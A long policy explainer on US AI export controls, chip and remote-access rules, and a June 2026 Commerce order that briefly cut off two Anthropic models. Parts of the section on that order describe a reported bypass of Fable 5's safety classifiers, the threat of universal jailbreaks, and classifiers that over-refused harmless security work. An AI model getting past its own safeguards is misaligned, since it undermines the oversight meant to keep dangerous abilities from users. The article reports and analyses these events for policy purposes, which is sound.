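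The standard quota for a tier 2 country was 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and a country could double it by giving the US government certain assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year needed no licence. Large cloud companies from tier 1 countries could apply for a general approval to build data centres abroad, but they could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one tier 2 country. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The Biden administration was trying to decide where the world's AI data centres would be, as well as to keep chips from China.

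### Control number 4E091

A new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model, though it would probably have covered some by the end of 2025.

Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. A closed model was also exempt if it had been trained with less computing than a developer would have needed to match the best open-weight model. BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model's weights when anyone could download an equally good model. This threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved, and a strong enough open-weight release could have exempted many closed models at once.

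The control also applied to a small open-weight model if a developer trained it further in private beyond a set threshold. The result counted as a controlled closed model if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in total, the threshold was therefore 5 × 10^25.

The E in their classification stands for technology, so showing such weights to a foreign employee in California would have been a deemed export. BIS made an exception for permanent regular employees of companies based in tier 1. Without that exception, American developers might have needed licences for many of their own researchers.

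The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on controlled American chips. For example, a French company that had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France would have needed a US licence to transfer the weights to a Polish company. BIS would have refused the licence by default, even though both companies are in the EU's single market and neither the model nor its developer is American.

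### Why the rule failed

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Trump administration said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in the second tier. One of these was Poland, which had been buying American weapons on a large scale but was given the same quota as countries with no American alliance.

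Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule by announcement left its text in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China to a different section of the regulations. It was therefore unclear whether that requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS told exporters that the requirement had been in force all along.

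BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, but in July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one. In November BIS removed most of the rule from the regulations, including 4E091, so the control list now has no entry written for model weights.

### Sales to China and the Emirates

The Trump administration has since made narrower rules for particular buyers, some of which loosen the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify,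 but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too fast.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Its shipments of the product to China may not exceed half its shipments to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. Since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for testing, where they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out. The tariff would give the government revenue from chips it had kept out of China for three years.

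BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A company in Shanghai may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s than its subsidiary in Singapore. That is hard to justify on security grounds, unless BIS thinks it can monitor direct sales more easily than sales through third countries.

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into group A:5, but it still requires a licence for AI chips unless the recipient is on an approved list, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The list includes Emirati government agencies and local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies. It also includes two Emirati AI companies, but their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase BIS has not defined. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to be a template for other Gulf and strategic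 partners. If so, an ally's access to AI chips will depend on which of its companies Washington approves and for how long.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips could legally rent remote access to them. BIS gave its opinion in 2009, and repeated it in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That view made sense when companies rented computing power mostly for routine work such as payroll.

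Introl, a data-centre services company, reports in its article *Remote Access Security Act* that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent secured 15,000 through contracts worth $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat some remote access as an export.

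On 16 November BIS used its existing powers instead to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

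The threshold is 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that are linked to work as a unit. That is the equivalent of about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and about ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold therefore cannot train a frontier model at a single site quickly enough to be useful. It can still adapt existing models and serve them to customers. It could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training but would work well for answering users' questions. It is unclear whether BIS would treat that as evasion, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold before it becomes final.

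The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning buyers there are unusually likely to pass the chips on to someone who isn't allowed to have them. INF Tech got around the controls by renting chips in Indonesia, which was legal at the time. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Neither case explains why Brazil is on the list.

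Companies based in the United States do not need the new country licence if they file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore put a data centre in Malaysia with less paperwork than a Malaysian company can. The rule favours American ownership of the computing power in all five countries, whether or not anyone intended this.

Singapore's government replied that the country is a trusted business hub and does not condone companies using their links with it to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It is discussing the details with American officials, who have some leverage, since BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee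 on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

BIS also made it harder for designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have AI chips made to order. Chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise, and these designers now have fewer ways to show that it is not. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the whole rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is unusual for such a technical regulation and suggests that the White House wanted to decide the matter itself.

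### One order under the current rules

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants 2,000 Nvidia H200s for a data centre in Johor. Malaysians own the company, and the servers will come from a factory in Taiwan.

1. The seller first checks whether American law applies. It does, because the chips are products of American technology, even if they never enter the United States.
2. The chips fall under 3A090 and the finished servers under 4A090, so both are controlled.
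3. Malaysia is one of the five added countries, and the buyer is not American, so the seller needs a licence. If the buyer were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American company, the seller would only have to report the sale.
4. The seller checks who owns the buyer. A Chinese parent company would mean a presumption of refusal.
5. The seller asks who will use the chips. The cloud company plans to rent 500 of them to a game studio in Shenzhen. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so this comes to 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold.

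BIS grants the licence and the servers arrive. A year later the studio asks for 300 more chips, which would bring its total to 800, or 12.6 million TPP. The cloud company now needs a second licence, although no chip will move and the customer is the same. BIS will probably learn of the change only if the company reports it or an investigator looks at its contracts.

If a Japanese company placed the same order for Osaka, the seller would not need the country licence. But the limit on Chinese customers would still apply, so a deal like Tencent's with Datasection now needs a licence too.

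### Chipmaking tools and the allies

American export law extends so far beyond the country's borders partly because the United States does not make everything the controls depend on. To stop China from making its own AI chips, Washington has needed the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the chipmaking equipment.

American pressure on the Dutch government began well before the 2022 controls. In 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration, the Dutch let a licence lapse that would have allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Dutch did the same for the more advanced of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, an older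 type than EUV. China can use these machines to make fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more waste.

| Jurisdiction | Main controls on chips and chipmaking tools | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV and advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography; since 2025, more measuring and inspection tools | National licences by type of machine, without naming China |
| Japan | 23 kinds of tools for making, cleaning and inspecting chips | National licences, with easier terms for trusted countries |
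| Britain | Since 2024, some advanced semiconductor technology, alongside quantum computers | National additions to the control list |
| European Union | Since late 2025, more chipmaking tools and some advanced chips on the common list | Member states grant the licences and may add controls of their own |

None of these governments claims the power over foreign-made goods that the United States does. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine from the Netherlands, but it does not try to control every chip later made with it.

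The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes recent American attempts to coordinate controls within small groups of like-minded states. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older forum for coordinating export controls, works by consensus and includes Russia, which makes it hard to agree there on controls aimed at China. A small group can move faster, but companies in its member states lose sales that companies elsewhere may pick up.

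The United States has also used its own rules to press its partners to adopt similar controls. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later, so that ASML would apply in The Hague instead of Washington. When BIS extended its reach over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Washington may therefore control an ally's exports itself unless the ally adopts similar controls. This pressure has brought allied controls on chipmaking machines considerably closer to American ones, though the Dutch and Japanese have generally acted later than Washington wanted and covered less.

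### Smuggling and results

Known rentals provide much less computing power than the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (660,000 H100-equivalents in its middle estimate). The INF Tech and Tencent deals together come to roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, since a Blackwell chip has a little over twice the TPP of an H100. But these are only two deals that became public, and companies had no duty to report others until November, so the true total for rentals could be many times higher.

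Legal sales could soon matter as much as smuggling. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for instance, the January rule would let it apply for licences to send 500,000 to China, or three-quarters of the smuggling estimate. BIS can refuse any of these licences. It predicted only about 100 more applications a year, but a single application can cover a great many chips.

The controls have so far been much better at limiting China's supply of chips than at limiting what its laboratories do with them. China has far less AI computing power than one would expect from its money and engineers. Smugglers charge for their risk, and a company that depends on them cannot plan a data centre as Microsoft can. But Chinese laboratories' models are still only months behind. Better enforcement would probably widen that gap.

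## The June 2026 order that cut off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had previously applied export controls to AI chips and, on paper, to model weights, but never to the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer, Anthropic, could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

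### The release and the letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

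Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety in case someone got slightly past them.

The US government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). On 2 June the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing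 frontier models before release and disclaimed any compulsory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration on Thursday 11 June, according to the podcast ChinaTalk. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

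News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes the order's main terms. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "until further notice", including deemed exports, which are releases to foreign people inside the United States. The order therefore applied to a customer in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

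The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so any conversation it allowed on the two models might have been a violation. It disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, although Lutnick had not told it to cut Americans off. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models stayed available worldwide.

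### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick justified the order by the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave Anthropic no details of the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a fuller public explanation from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown a bypass serious enough to make a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused.

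Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

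Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and badly wanted its product back on sale. Still, CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, a security news article, describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. If that is right, the order did not keep those abilities from a Chinese intelligence service, which could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7.

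The government's better argument was about future jailbreaks. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities at once. With Fable 5, that would give the public something close to Mythos 5. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that such bypasses were coming soon. A cautious official might prefer to act before then, because nobody can undo an attack.

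However, the same worry applies to every capable model with safeguards. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. To justify singling out Fable 5, the government needed evidence that its safeguards were unusually close to failing, and it published none. The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* gives a different reason for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why Mythos 5 was included, but neither Anthropic's statements nor Reuters' account of the letter mentions such a breach.

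More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The letter later had over 300 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, according to Corsummit (2026). The signatories argued that the order took a good tool away from defenders while adversaries kept advancing. This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because some security professionals had already complained that Fable's safeguards blocked much of their routine defensive work.

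### How access came back

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, citing "significant progress". According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, or to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the terms. He left the restriction on Fable 5, the more heavily protected model, in place for another four days.

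| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

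The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on their access, although it no longer needed a licence to provide it.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when the public regained access.

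CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the original safeguards, the department had acted against a model that its own specialists considered well protected. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the company gives no test figures.

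Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff available to help the testers. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic said these commitments built on nearly two years of voluntary cooperation. Lutnick, however, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the system announced on 2 June did not require approval.

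With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun to write a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scores four things:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find or learn it.

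By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. But Anthropic proposed the scale while defending itself against that report, so an independent body would have to test it before governments could rely on it. The government had not published a scale when it issued the order. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure because it lacks a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

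### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and months of negotiation had failed. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

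The cases have produced opposite results because Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic (2026) identifies in its appeal brief as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, suspended the designation under section 3252 in March. She struck it down on 27 August, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

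On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

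The June order can be read as a continuation of this campaign. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation on 3 June, nine days before the order. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. Judge Lin later found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in the designation she struck down.

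Commerce may instead have had a security concern of its own. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to invent a problem. Commerce also withdrew the order after a technical fix, while the Pentagon continued its dispute with the company. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

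OpenAI's treatment also supports the second reading. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners. The government was therefore also willing to hold back a competitor's model, though it threatened only Anthropic with prosecution. The security concern was probably real. The earlier quarrel may still help explain why the government issued an order so quickly, but no court has examined Lutnick's motives.

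### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which Commerce had used before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This letter restricted access to a hosted model for anyone who was not American. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter gave.

The first was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item under its authority if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The item does not have to be on the control list, which mattered because BIS had stopped enforcing the list's only entry for model weights. But the provision is limited to particular countries, and the order also covered Canadians and Japanese.

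The government could reply that diversion often runs through third countries. A Chinese agency might well use an account in Canada, and the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation hid behind resellers and thousands of false accounts. That is a good reason to look beyond China's borders, but it does not explain why a Canadian account is riskier than an American one, since an agency prepared to lie about its identity can also claim to be in the United States. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or use.

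The second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is not tied to a list of hostile countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Even this ground applies only if using the model counts as receiving an export.

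There are three things that Anthropic might have exported: the model's weights, its answers, or access to it.

Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. If the weights are controlled at all, a foreign employee who handles them is probably receiving a controlled release. Customers never receive them. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for some of Anthropic's foreign staff, yet Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff for Mythos 5 in his first round of concessions. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

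Some answers might also count as exports. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could be technology, and the user would have received it. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published by the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention any particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, as classifiers do, but not refusing to help foreign users with harmless tasks such as writing a cover letter.

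The order could cover ordinary customers only if access itself counted as an export, and Commerce's past positions are against that. Under BIS's advisory opinions on remote computing, using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that having "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer, but not the weights, architecture or source code.

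In January, the House of Representatives had also passed its bill to control remote access, which suggests its members doubted that BIS already had this power. This is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove a doubt.

### Distillation and the comparison with object code

Commerce could argue that each answer from a model may release a small part of its technology, since others can distil the model from its answers. Anthropic would be badly placed to dismiss this argument, because it has told the government that Chinese companies copied Claude's abilities this way.

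Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled engineer can, with slow and difficult work, turn object code back into something like the source code that programmers wrote, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone could use them to distill the model.

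Commerce could object that companies already carry out distillation on an industrial scale, with millions of automated questions, while reverse engineering a large program takes years of expert labour. But the test under the regulations is what the exporter has revealed, and distillation reveals less of the original than reverse engineering does. An engineer who works backwards from object code may recover much of the program's design, whereas a company that distils Claude never recovers its weights and instead trains different ones that produce similar answers.

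The comparison is more useful for the French student in Boston than for the customer in London, because the exclusion for object code applies only to releases inside the United States. A company that sends object code to Germany is still exporting software. Anthropic's best argument for the London customer is that it sent an answer abroad while the model stayed where it was.

The distillation theory is also far too broad. People can distil any hosted model, so every answer from every American model would be an export, including those from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept selling abroad while the order was in force. The theory is a poor reading of the existing rule, though distillation may be a good reason for Congress to write a new one.

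Rozenshtein was more generous to the government, calling its legal authority plausible. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The government's case was reasonable for weights, arguable for some answers, and weak for the general ban on foreign customers.

Other laws would not have served the government much better. Harvard Law Review considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. The Treasury has used the Act to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred its use to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such materials.

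Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because export law does not cover software that a company has already distributed widely. The argument seems doubtful because Fable 5 was a hosted model, which people outside the company could use but not copy.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The American company had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and said the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational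 materials.

Access returned eight days later, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, confirms that the suit was over by the end of July. One of the firm's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

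Legion was sensible to stop once it had its model back, but the government's theory remains untested, and the same thing could easily happen again. An order that lasts less than three weeks can disrupt businesses worldwide and end before a judge has read the arguments.

### What the order showed about American power

The US government can stop foreigners from using an American model within hours, even when its legal authority is doubtful. A company can challenge in court an order it thinks is unlawful, but its executives may face prosecution if it ignores the order and loses. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It publicly called the order wrong but complied the same evening. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* observes that Washington had done what other countries feared and used a "kill switch" on models they depend on.

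Such an order is easier to sustain for weeks than for years. American customers lost access too, and they complained to their own government. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, in the government's case because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign users had little influence of their own, and the only customer known to have sued was American.

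That restraint may weaken if AI developers build ways to check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. With them in place, the next order could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' access, and the administration would face much less pressure at home to lift it.

The government may not need an order. It obtained a limited release of GPT-5.6 by asking, and Anthropic now gives officials early access to its most sensitive models, though no law requires it. Since June, developers have had good reason to think that refusing a request from Commerce could lead to an order. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote that the administration's stumbles on AI policy over the past two years showed the risks of "ad hoc,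 transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same bureau that had stopped Fable was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China.

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have formal power to block models that fail, with protection against political favouritism. The government issued the June order without an independent assessment or a published standard.

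The central legal question, whether remote use is itself an export, is still open. Commerce withdrew the order without giving up the claim behind it, so it could still send another company the same kind of letter. Its November rule on renting chips does not settle the question either. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for the chips that go into a data centre, so BIS did not have to claim that remote use is an export. Model weights are now off the control list, so the government has less written law on models than it had in June.

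Congress could answer the question by passing the remote-access bill or a licensing law for frontier models. BIS could instead publish a control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, where BIS could define the models that concern it by their technical features. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence, and foreign customers would know which ones they might lose access to.

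## Rules for frontier developers in the United States

No federal statute requires an American company to test a frontier model, publish a safety plan or report an accident. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois, whose laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Congress is considering bills that would replace those state laws with national rules.

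### Federal testing by agreement

President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has given the president the power to do so. This one gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release:

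1. The agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
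4. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify.

The order disclaims any intention to create compulsory licensing, but the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic ten days later relied on export law, so it did not contradict the order's text, though it was hard to reconcile with its spirit. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had welcomed the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI".

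The White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). It kept the document confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, especially for the rules for choosing partners, since early access to a leading model is commercially valuable.

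CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute the same day, but no law requires either body to accept the other's results.

CAISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and it has no statute of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. The June executive order does not mention CAISI by name. It assigns an intelligence agency to decide which models matter. That agency knows a great deal about hacking but will rarely be able to tell the public what it found.

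### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm is xAI. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft.

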